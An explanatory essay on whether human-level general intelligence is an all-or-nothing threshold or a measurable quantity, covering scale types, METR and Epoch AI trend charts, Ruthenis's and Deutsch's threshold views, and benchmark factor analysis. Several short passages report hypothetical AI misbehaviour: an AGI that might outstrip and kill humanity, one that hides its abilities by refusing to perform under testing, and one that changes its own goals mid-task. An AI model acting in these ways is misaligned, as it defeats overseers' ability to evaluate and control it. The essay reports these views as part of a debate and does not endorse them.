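# Is human-level general intelligence a threshold or a measurable quantity?

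## What a threshold is, what a quantity is, and what "exponential" requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Many AI forecasts concern when such a system will arrive, but forecasters disagree about what kind of event that would be. Some think a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, so AGI would arrive on a particular date. Others treat general intelligence as a quantity, which today's systems have to some degree and next year's will have more of, and they plot its growth and extend the trend.

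The two best-known charts of AI progress look very different. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score per model. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 162 in June 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length has doubled every four months, or grown eightfold a year. On ordinary axes, the ECI is close to a straight line, while the time horizon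 looks flat for years and then rises steeply, even though the charts cover much the same years and many of the same models.

Much of the contrast between METR's exponential trend and Epoch AI's linear one comes from how each organisation numbers its vertical axis, not from a mistake in arithmetic. To compare trends, Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) first took the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which put progress on a roughly linear scale. People who cite the charts often overlook this. A critic quoted in Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* lists METR's measure, the ECI and RE-Bench (a set of machine-learning research tasks) as all showing "rapid, exponential growth", though Epoch calls the ECI's recent trend linear.

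### AGI and benchmarks

The term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Early definitions included physical work, but as robots lagged behind, most definitions shrank to what a person can do at a computer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other people use the term to mean flexible reasoning or the ability to learn new skills.

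A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the percentage solved. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares benchmarks to student exams. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) calls the typical benchmark a grab-bag of tasks with a scoring rule attached. FrontierMath, for instance, has some 300 mathematics problems that are hard for people, and a model that solves half of them scores 50%.

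### What people mean by a threshold

The word covers at least three things in this debate, and arguments often start with one of them and finish with another.

Some properties don't come in degrees. A whole number is either even or not, and a computing device either can run any program, given enough memory and time, or can't. A pocket calculator that only adds and multiplies can't, however fast it gets, while a slow machine that stores instructions, tests conditions and jumps back to an earlier step can. Engineers may arrive at such a machine through years of small improvements, but it makes no sense to say it was 90% able to run any program a week before it worked. Someone who thinks general intelligence is a threshold property will give little weight to a rising benchmark score, because the score could climb for decades without the property appearing, or the property could appear in a system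 that scores badly.

Another kind of threshold is a level at which effects change sharply, even though the underlying quantity can vary smoothly through it. In a nuclear chain reaction, each splitting atom sets off, on average, some number *k* of further splittings. A small, smooth increase in *k* from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the outcome greatly. After a thousand generations, a reaction with *k* = 0.99 has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting size, while one with *k* = 1.01 has grown about twenty-thousandfold. Science News reports that some companies present AGI as a threshold for transforming society, and they presumably mean a threshold of this kind. Their claim depends on facts about laboratories, markets and institutions as well as the AI system, so a smooth curve of ability is compatible with it but does little to support it.

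Other thresholds are lines people draw for convenience, like the pass mark of an exam. OpenAI's definition is one of these, at least on its face. The share of economically valuable work at which AI systems outperform people could be 10%, 40% or 70%, and the word "most" puts the line at half. Nothing special has to happen between 49% and 51%. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", which are also drawn lines. Drawing a line is reasonable, but the date on which a system crosses it depends partly on where people choose to put it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and doubted that people would agree even on the year, according to Scientific American.

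### Order, intervals and ratios

If ability comes in degrees, it still matters what kind of scale those degrees form. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, set out the vocabulary that most people still use for kinds of scale. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had just spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and its members were still about as divided as when they started. Stevens, a psychologist, proposed asking how freely one can change the numbers on a scale without making it unfit for its purpose.

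On an **ordinal scale**, one can replace every value *x* with *f*(*x*), where *f* is any function that keeps the order. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. Such a scale supports "A is better than B" and "this is the best model so far", but it gives no information about the size of the gaps. Stevens classed most of the scales that psychologists use as ordinal, and he described intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate a stronger type of scale.

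On an **interval scale**, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The scale can be renumbered only by a formula of the form *x*′ = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, such as the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 1.8, add 32). Ratios of differences stay the same, because subtracting removes *b* and dividing cancels *a*. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is half as big as a rise from 100 to 120, and this is also true in Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

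A **ratio scale** has equal units and a true zero, so its values can be rescaled only by multiplying them by a constant (*x*′ = *ax*). Length, weight and periods of time are on ratio scales. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

Stevens also described a weaker type, the nominal scale, on which numbers serve only as names, like those on footballers' shirts.

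As Hand's *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways to represent length, so Stevens wanted people to rely only on statistics that do not depend on which unit they chose. Statisticians dispute how strictly to apply this rule. *Measurement Theory* discusses one such argument, an email exchange that Warren Sarle and Paul Velleman led in the early 1990s. Stevens was fairly relaxed about the rule and allowed that "illegal" averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. But that allowance concerns which calculations are worth trying, and does not justify claiming that ability has doubled when it has risen by a tenth on an equally legitimate scale.

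Claims about thresholds also differ in the kind of scale they require. "This system has passed the line" requires only a ranking, because renumbering the scale without changing the order leaves the system on the same side of the line. "Halfway to the line" requires equal intervals and an agreed starting point. "Half as able as a human" requires a true zero.

### Four models and four curves

Suppose a company releases one model a year for four years, and the models score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some test of ability. The first row below gives those scores, and each of the other rows renumbers them without changing their order. The last column divides the last yearly gain by the first.

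| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Final gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score *x* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Logarithm of *x* (base 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Square of *x* | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| *x* ÷ (1 + *x*) | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | about 0.5 |

With the original scores, ability doubles every year. On a logarithmic scale, the same models improve in equal steps. Squaring the scores doubles the growth rate, so ability doubles every six months. The bottom row converts the scores to percentages, as a benchmark with a maximum might, and progress seems to level off. The models rank in the same order in every row, from Model 1 (lowest) to Model 4 (highest).

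If the test only ranks models, all four rows represent the same facts equally well, and the question of whether progress is speeding up has no answer. If the scores in the top row have equal intervals, the other three rows distort the picture, and the final year brought four times as much progress as the first. We can't tell which case holds from the scores alone. We need some outside reason to believe that going from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 2 to 3.

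### Two meanings of exponential growth

"Ability doubles every four months" means that the level of ability, whatever it is now, will be twice as high in four months. This holds only on a scale with a true zero. Adding 100 to each score in the top row of the table gives 101, 102, 104 and 108, which no longer double.

Something does survive the shift, however. The steps are still 1, 2 and 4. So there is a weaker claim, that each step is larger than the last by a constant factor, and for this equal intervals are enough. In symbols, let

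*x*(*t*) = *c* + *A* · 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *c* is a constant, *A* is positive and *d* is a length of time. The gain over one period of length *d*, starting at time *t*, is *A* · 2^(*t*/*d*), which is twice the gain over the period before it. Renumbering by *ax* + *b* changes *c* and *A* and leaves *d* alone. The doubling time of the *steps* is therefore a real feature of anything on an interval scale. The *level* doubles every *d* only if *c* is zero, and on an interval scale it is a matter of convention whether *c* is zero. An ordinal scale supports neither claim, since on such a scale one may take the logarithm and make all the steps equal.

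Epoch's comparison of trends uses the weaker form. One of the eight curves the researchers fitted is an exponential plus a free constant. They point out that fitting it to the logarithm of METR's time horizons implies double-exponential growth in the time horizons themselves. That is a very different forecast from exponential growth in the time horizons.

The ECI can at most support the weaker claim. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The percentage improvement between them depends on this choice. It is 15% on Epoch's scale, but would be 67% for the same data if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50. Even the equal intervals depend on a modelling assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the index, assumes that a model's accuracy on a benchmark rises roughly in line with its capability,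 except where the benchmark is too easy or too hard.

Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that a horizon has doubled. Taking logarithms is also legitimate, which Stevens allowed only on ratio scales. Switching from minutes to hours shifts every logarithm by the same amount, whereas moving an arbitrary zero would change the curve's shape. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. But these are minutes of human work. To draw conclusions about ability, one would also have to know that equal multiples of time are equal steps for an AI system, and there is evidence against that. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going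 from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Much recent alarm rests on another kind of claim, that progress is now "twice as fast". After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at nearly double its pace of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This ratio does not imply that the models are twice as able. It compares differences in score, so the index needs no true zero, but a point must represent as much improvement today as it did in 2024. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can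 do little to test this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Growth of inputs and growth of ability

Some exponentials in AI raise none of these difficulties. Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. Computing capacity has a true zero, as does money, but both are inputs. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI wrote that exponentially larger investments and inputs can lead to "large advances in performance", using "exponentially" only for the inputs.

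Exponential growth in computing capacity can produce either linear or exponential growth in ability, depending on how the two are related. If each doubling of capacity adds a fixed amount to ability, and capacity doubles every seven months, ability rises in a straight line for as long as funding sustains the doubling. If ability is instead proportional to the square root of capacity, it grows exponentially and doubles every fourteen months. Measurements of capacity alone cannot distinguish these cases. Measurements of ability can, but only if the scale does more than rank ability, because replacing each score with its logarithm preserves the ranking and turns the second case into the first.

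## The view that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it

People who describe general ability in terms of doubling times or equal intervals assume that it comes in degrees. Others think it is a threshold property, like the ability to run any program.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, argued for this view at length in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Ruthenis expected most alignment methods to fail, and he traced his pessimism to a single belief, that "the general-intelligence property is binary". On this view, a system with the property is far more capable than any system without it and thinks in a different way. He saw the same outlook in the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, though he stressed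 that he wasn't speaking for them. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, also believes in an all-or-nothing threshold, but he would reject most of what Ruthenis concludes from it.

### Turing-completeness

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Each table defines a machine for one job, such as adding or sorting. Turing showed that one of these machines, the universal machine, can do the job of any other. The other machine's table is written on the universal machine's tape as data, and the universal machine looks up each step and carries it out. A system is **Turing-complete** if it can imitate every such machine, given enough memory and time. Any two Turing-complete systems can therefore compute the same things, though one may take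 far longer.

A universal computer can be very simple. Computer scientists have designed universal machines with only one instruction. They have also proved that Rule 110 is universal. It is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, yet given enough time it can compute anything a supercomputer can.

Ruthenis uses Turing-completeness as proof that at least one important ability is all-or-nothing. He also draws an analogy with probability theory. In a textbook Ruthenis cites, the physicist E. T. Jaynes explained that anyone who assigns numbers to the plausibility of claims must follow the ordinary rules of probability to meet a few basic consistency requirements. One such requirement is that two valid ways of reaching a conclusion give the same number. So there is sometimes only one mathematically good way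 to do something, and every mind that does it well will do it that way. Neither analogy shows that this is true of general intelligence, and Ruthenis offered them only to make the idea seem less strange.

### The argument about minds

Ruthenis's case for this view starts from the claim that people can imagine and reason about any mathematical object. When a system has too many parts to keep in mind, people group the parts and reason about the groups, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. The groups follow different rules from their parts (a ball doesn't behave like the particles inside it), but people learn those rules too. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, people can in principle understand everything in it. Some systems are too complicated for anyone's working memory, but pen and paper help, and Ruthenis considers this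 a quantitative limit that doesn't narrow the range of things people can understand.

He then argues that any generally capable agent would need this same ability. An agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it can't store a complete copy of it and has to rely on simplified models. It also can't know what the next model will have to look like, since chemistry, quantum mechanics and geopolitics have little in common. An agent that can cope anywhere must therefore be able to build and use any model.

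Ruthenis gives his most exact definition in the discussion under the essay, where he splits universal capability into two parts. The first is the ability to construct arbitrary mathematical objects, which lets a mind describe new situations and requires it to be Turing-complete. The second is a planner that can use any object the mind constructs to pursue a goal. He calls this planner general intelligence, and he says it is all-or-nothing because Turing-completeness is.

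To illustrate, he asks the reader to imagine losing all memory of tic-tac-toe, hearing the rules again, and having an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. He expects the reader to win easily, but doubts that they would do it by playing random games mentally and slowly learning from the results. Most people would see from the rules almost at once that the centre square is a good move, and only then start trying things out. He thinks animals can't do this. An animal that meets a new fruit learns in one step, by tasting it, what the fruit is and whether to eat it.

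The argument is weakest in claiming that the planner's all-or-nothing character comes from Turing-completeness. Planners that can use any model in principle may still differ in ability, since some may use most models badly or only after a century of thought. Ruthenis could answer that he is asking only whether the planner accepts every model, which is a yes-or-no matter by definition. That is fair, but it leaves open how much a system loses by falling just short.

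Ruthenis thinks it loses a great deal, but computer science gives some reason for doubt. In some programming languages, the programmer must state in advance how many times each loop will run. Such a language is not Turing-complete, and there are functions that no program in it can compute. But it can still express nearly every calculation that people carry out in practice. The analogy with computation doesn't show that minds are different, though they may be.

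### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch describes a "jump to universality", in which people improve a system little by little for a narrow purpose until one more small improvement lets it do everything in its domain. Tally marks and Roman numerals, for example, become impractical for large numbers, but ten digits can represent any whole number because each digit's value depends on its position. Deutsch thinks something similar happened to our ancestors' minds. He calls people universal explainers, meaning they can come to explain anything that can be explained. He allows that there could be levels in between, but knows of no good argument for them.

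Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this to AI. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can imitate any other, so a human brain can think anything that an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. A laptop is also a universal computer, so universality can't be what sets people apart. Deutsch thinks the difference is in the program, which lets people create explanations. He says no existing AI can do this.

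Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people come up with new ideas by guessing and then criticising their guesses. A child watching an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what the groove is for. Bayesian updating, which revises the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can choose among the guesses the child already has but can't produce a new one. In *Creative blocks*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Deutsch says that the ability that distinguishes human brains is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities", and that nobody can specify it the way they can specify what other programs do.

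Deutsch denies that the mathematics Ruthenis treats as correct reasoning could produce new ideas by itself. The two also disagree about goals. Ruthenis thinks every step of general reasoning aims at some outcome, and that the outcome can be anything. Deutsch thinks goals are ideas like any others, which a thinking being invents and revises, so an AGI playing chess might decide halfway through to aim for the most interesting position instead of a win.

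They therefore disagree about how to build one. Ruthenis expects that gradient descent, the automatic adjustment by which developers train today's neural networks, will produce general intelligence once someone finds the right network design. Deutsch thinks developers will have to stop setting a testable target and training a program to meet it. They also disagree about what would happen afterwards, so believing in the threshold evidently doesn't commit anyone to a particular forecast. Ruthenis fears that an AGI would soon outstrip humanity and might kill everyone. Deutsch regards AGIs as people, who might turn out to be criminals but have no inherent tendency to violence, and he thinks it is a fallacy to worry that they would be to us as we are to insects.

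An obvious difficulty for both is that many people never explain anything very hard. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch whether people who couldn't explain quantum computing refute the theory of universal explainers. Deutsch allowed that brain damage can make some tasks impossible for a person. But when 24% of the population can't do something, he said, the cause must be their software and not their hardware. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can always attribute a person's failure to missing software, lack of time or lack of memory. Anyone who excuses people's failures this way should explain why the same excuses don't apply to a language model that fails a test.

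### When the effects come later

Ruthenis adds that the mechanism of general intelligence may appear in a system some time before the system's behaviour visibly changes. *Homo sapiens* spent thousands of years hunting and gathering with modern-sized brains before starting civilisation. A new general planner might have little computing power, the rest of the system might seldom use it, or habits might override it. The system might also lack skill in directing it. Ruthenis calls such a system a "weak" AGI and says that learned routines would still determine most of its behaviour.

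Deutsch also has to explain this long delay, but his explanation is different. He argues that if early humans had used their creativity to innovate, each innovation would have made others possible and progress would have been rapid. In his account, they instead used it to copy their elders faithfully, and their cultures suppressed any wish to do otherwise, so almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years.

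On either account, a system could cross the threshold without an abrupt change in any benchmark curve. Someone who believes in the threshold therefore can't treat smooth curves as evidence against it or a sudden rise in scores as evidence for it, at least without looking inside the system.

Ruthenis thinks the delay would be much shorter for AI. Developers already train models with far more computation than a minimal general intelligence would need, so a planner that formed during training might become superhuman within a few steps of the same run. One reader asked why the jump shouldn't stop at or below human level, which would leave time for experiments. Ruthenis replied that developers wouldn't recognise what they had and would keep training it.

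### Language models as stores of routines

In Ruthenis's example, a current language model is told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj. It answers 2, although that string almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. This is learning of a sort, but he finds it unimpressive. He thinks the model has a routine for arithmetic with a blank for the variable's name, and it fills in the blank.

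He claims that language models do everything this way. The routine for filling in a variable sits under one for solving arithmetic equations, which sits under one for equations in general, which sits under one for mathematical reasoning, all with blanks to fill. Other trees of routines cover philosophy, physics and literary analysis. Asked to ponder the meaning of life in the manner of Genghis Khan, a model combines several of them. There are so many possible combinations that a model will have something suitable for almost any prompt. But in his view, a model gains new routines only through training and can't make its own afterward. Using two terms from psychology, he says language models have a wealth of *crystallized* intelligence (stored knowledge and skill) and no *fluid* intelligence (the ability to work out something unfamiliar).

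He concedes that enough routines would eventually add up to full generality, but he thinks this approach would take far too many resources.

On this basis, Ruthenis predicted in 2023 that scaling up language models would not produce AGI. Someone would first have to find at least one new idea comparable in size to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. After that, capabilities would rise abruptly. He expected this in less than ten years, barring heavy regulation or a nuclear war. When a reader objected that zero fluid intelligence sounded like zero progress, he compared AGI to a technology with ten components. If engineers have worked out nine, the technology still doesn't work at all, but it may not be far off. The threshold view is therefore compatible with short timelines and with a sort of progress towards the threshold. This progress is in what engineers know,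 so a test of the unfinished machine may not detect it.

He thought there was less than a 2% chance that GPT-4 already had fluid intelligence, but he was only about 70% confident that the training methods of the time, or obvious variations on them, would fail to find the general algorithm.

### Why tests may not settle the matter

Ruthenis would not be persuaded that a language model has general intelligence if it learned a new board game from its rules, because the game may resemble others in its training data, and combining their strategies may be enough to play it. He would be persuaded if the model invented a whole new field of science, but hardly any human could do that, and he thinks a system capable of it would already be dangerous. Between these extremes, he sees a wide range of cases in which an advanced store of routines and a weak AGI behave alike.

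In the discussion he considers a more careful test, in which a model trained only on what humanity knew up to some date has to make discoveries that came later. If the gap between the date and the discoveries is short, they may need only a combination of existing ideas. A biologist who lacks a certain idea from physics may have to work it out afresh, but a language model has learned both subjects and can combine them. If the gap is long, say from 1940 to 2020, passing would take genius, and most humans would fail.

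His best suggestion is to choose an obscure branch of mathematics with few practical uses and lead the model through the field's later history. Each step should be small, but the whole sequence should be too long to complete in one step, so that the model can only finish by forming new concepts and building on them. He thinks the property could be tested this way, but that the test would be hard to arrange. Standard benchmarks fall far short of what would convince him.

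Deutsch goes further and expects any testing during the creation of an AGI to risk being counterproductive, because an AGI, unlike a chess program, has no fixed criterion of success and might refuse to show what it can do. He also rejects the idea that a program gets closer to being a person the longer it keeps a human judge guessing. He shares Turing's supposition that people will know an AGI when they see one, but he doesn't think this will help anyone build it.

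This view has a problem with consistency in how it judges humans and machines. A reader asked Ruthenis how he knew that humans are generally intelligent. Ruthenis cited introspection, the theoretical argument about Turing-completeness, and the lack of anything that people have proved unable to model. The reader preferred to cite the fact that people do science, and added that if this counts as evidence, tests of behaviour ought to work for machines too. Another reader doubted that people would notice the things they can't model. That doubt seems right, since a mind with blind spots would presumably also report that it had never met anything it couldn't model.

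### The replies

The most sustained criticism came from a commenter, cfoster0, who argued that if cognition is like computation, the threshold is probably very low and AI passed it long ago, perhaps with the recurrent neural networks of the mid-1990s. Since then, improvement would have come from more memory, better algorithms and above all more knowledge, all of which come in degrees. Ruthenis replied that if such small networks could have reached a simple and efficient general method, people would have discovered it by hand and now use it everywhere. He thinks a general planner is useful only in a system with a complicated model of the world and many learned habits, and is overkill for simple problems.

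But cfoster0 had not said the method would be efficient. A minimal universal computer can run any program but is still useless for most purposes, because someone has to find the programs. One example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its surroundings and gives simpler models more weight. Nobody can run AIXI, and as far as cfoster0 knew, practical approximations to it had not brought gains that matched their generality. Ruthenis answered that general intelligence is what allows a mind to derive useful knowledge systematically. This answer rescues the idea, but if the planner is worth little without a large stock of knowledge, and that stock grows gradually, then the benefits of having a planner may grow gradually too.

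Ruthenis then argued that if there were no general intelligence, we would expect to find species with mental abilities people can't understand, such as octopuses whose successful plans make no sense to us, and that there don't seem to be any. cfoster0 replied that people did find animal behaviour incomprehensible at first, and came to understand it because language and culture let them pool what they learned over many generations. On this account, people did so with abilities they share with other animals, and no extra ingredient is needed. Ruthenis thought that language and culture themselves require the all-or-nothing property, which would make the two explanations equivalent. By the end, he suspected that they would get no further without mathematical frameworks and experiments.

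Another reader accepted that universality is all-or-nothing but still expected no jump, because learned routines could become steadily more complex and general until they amounted to universality. Ruthenis replied that a system below the threshold needs outside feedback to master each new field, while a system above it can build new concepts on its own earlier ones, so its growth drives further growth. The reader pointed out that AI research already has feedback loops, since better AI helps researchers build better AI, and saw no reason for the new loop to be much stronger. Ruthenis argued that existing scientific data probably already contain the answers to many open questions, so a fast enough thinker could make progress faster than experiments do. That may be true, but it is a claim about science on which Turing-completeness has no bearing, so someone can accept the threshold and still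 reject a sudden change in effects.

Other readers doubted that language models have no general intelligence at all. One found it strange to place GPT-4 at 0 on a scale of general intelligence, and suggested comparing intelligence to a geometric series, whose sum grows faster and faster before it becomes infinite. Another predicted that a good test would find modest fluid intelligence in the language models of 2023 and a fairly continuous rise after that. The ARC-AGI puzzles are one attempt at such a test. A third, trying to apply the idea to actual minds, alternated between doubting that humans have general intelligence and believing that most animals and language models do. Ruthenis can consistently give GPT-4 a zero, since he holds that a big enough store of routines will look clever without any fluid intelligence. But he would need to describe what a small amount of fluid intelligence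 would look like, so that others could check that GPT-4 lacks it.

### Later statements

Ruthenis has kept his view as models have improved. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) predicted that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, which he pictured as vastly larger models that OpenAI might train by 2029, would bring "meaningless benchmark jumps, but nothing paradigm-shifting". He also expected that the newer method of training models to reason by trial and error would not carry over much to areas where answers are hard to check. OpenAI began rolling out a model named GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, though it may not be the size he had in mind. High benchmark scores alone can't refute his forecast, because he called such gains meaningless in advance. Useful work in areas where answers are hard to check would be much clearer evidence against it.

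In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis agreed that AI's rapid progress was "indisputable" but denied that it was progress towards AGI. He was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, but he gave about a 20% chance to a set of outcomes where they become a transformative technology or cause a catastrophe. In 2023 he had written that systems without general intelligence lack "truly transformative capabilities".

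In the recorded talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, Deutsch similarly maintained that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that AGI is inevitable but shows no sign of being imminent. His examples, however, come from an earlier period. In his 2019 essay, he wrote that every gain in AI had come from narrowing the range of a program's possible thoughts, citing chess engines, which improved by confining their search to ever fewer promising moves. This describes language models poorly, since much of their improvement came from training on more text about more subjects. Deutsch could still object that developers set the models' target and the models can't choose another, however high they score.

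## The view that general ability is one quantity, scored across many tests

Ruthenis and Deutsch both discount benchmark scores, but people who treat general ability as one quantity start from how strongly those scores correlate. A language model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding and science too, even though different people wrote the tests for different purposes.

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people. Someone who does well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tends to do better than average on others, such as arithmetic. Psychologists call the ability that the tests seem to measure in common the **g factor**, and they still argue about whether it is a real thing in the brain or only a summary of the correlations. A similar argument has begun about language models.

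### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and only a little lower, 0.68, for pairs from different categories.

Some of this agreement is due to the passage of time. Among children aged four to fourteen, those with bigger feet know more words because they are usually older. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks with sparse results spread over a long period show higher correlations. Psychologists usually avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Comparing AI models released within a few months of each other would give a cleaner figure, though there are fewer such models and their scores are closer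 together.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the difference between models as possible. The best single sum accounted for about half the variance. The twelve benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The sum is therefore fairly close to a plain average of a model's scores.

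To judge the half that this quantity leaves unexplained, Epoch ran the same analysis on random numbers arranged in a table of the same shape. Only one other component exceeded what chance produced, and only just. The rest looked like noise. One reason for caution is that most models have taken only some of the benchmarks. Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from the five models with the most similar scores, which probably makes the data look tidier than they are.

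The borderline component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", gives high weights to tests of carrying out long tasks on a computer and negative weights to tests of understanding video, judging physical scenes and solving very hard mathematics. The analyst showed this list to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

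Some researchers have found more dimensions. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) explained much of the variance in benchmark performance with a few components.

### One ability or many that rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large common component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers invest in them all.

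Benchmark scores would look roughly the same whether one general ability drives them all or developers improve each skill separately. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, whereas language models trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch treats "Claudiness", the pattern of strengths and weaknesses typical of Claude models, as weak evidence for the second possibility, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which would be an odd use of money if one kind of training improved everything. But that spending proves little by itself, since training on specialised tasks might still improve performance on others.

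The distinction matters more for forecasts than for describing today's models. An average of many separate abilities can be a good summary, as a price index is of thousands of prices. But in a contingent world, the average will keep rising only while developers can afford to work on everything at once, and a high average is little reason to expect skill at something nobody trained the model to do. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the common component. But outsiders don't know what developers put in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model.

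### Item response theory

Whatever the explanation for the common component, someone who wants to track it needs a number for each model. A simple average won't do, because models have not all taken the same tests and newer tests tend to be harder. Examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different papers. They can solve it with item response theory, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapts this method to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Its central formula is

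score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Here *m* is a model, *b* is a benchmark, and the score runs from 0 to 1. *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. The function σ, which statisticians call a link function, is an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between them into a score. It gives 50% when the gap is zero, and 73%, 88% and 95% when its input *z* is 1, 2 and 3, but never reaches 100%. The slope *α*, or discrimination, sets how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability, and is low when the benchmark mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones.

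Suppose that *α* = 1 on some benchmark, and that model A scores 88% on it and model B scores 27%. To recover the gap between capability and difficulty, one runs the curve backwards:

*C* − *D* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) when *α* = 1

where *p* is the score. For A this is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2, and for B it is ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about −1. The models are therefore 3 units apart. If *α* were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

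The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), are about 7.3 to 1 for A and 0.37 to 1 for B. Units of capability are equal in the sense that each extra unit multiplies the odds on this benchmark by *e*, or about 2.7, wherever the model starts.

The method can also compare models that share no tests. Suppose A takes a harder benchmark, also with a slope of 1, and scores 50%. The harder benchmark's difficulty then equals A's capability. A newer model, C, takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above A. Since A is 3 units above B, C is 4 units above B.

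Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so the researchers started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then had a computer adjust them all together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, they had 255 unknowns to estimate from 1,324 scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because the procedure depends on overlap.

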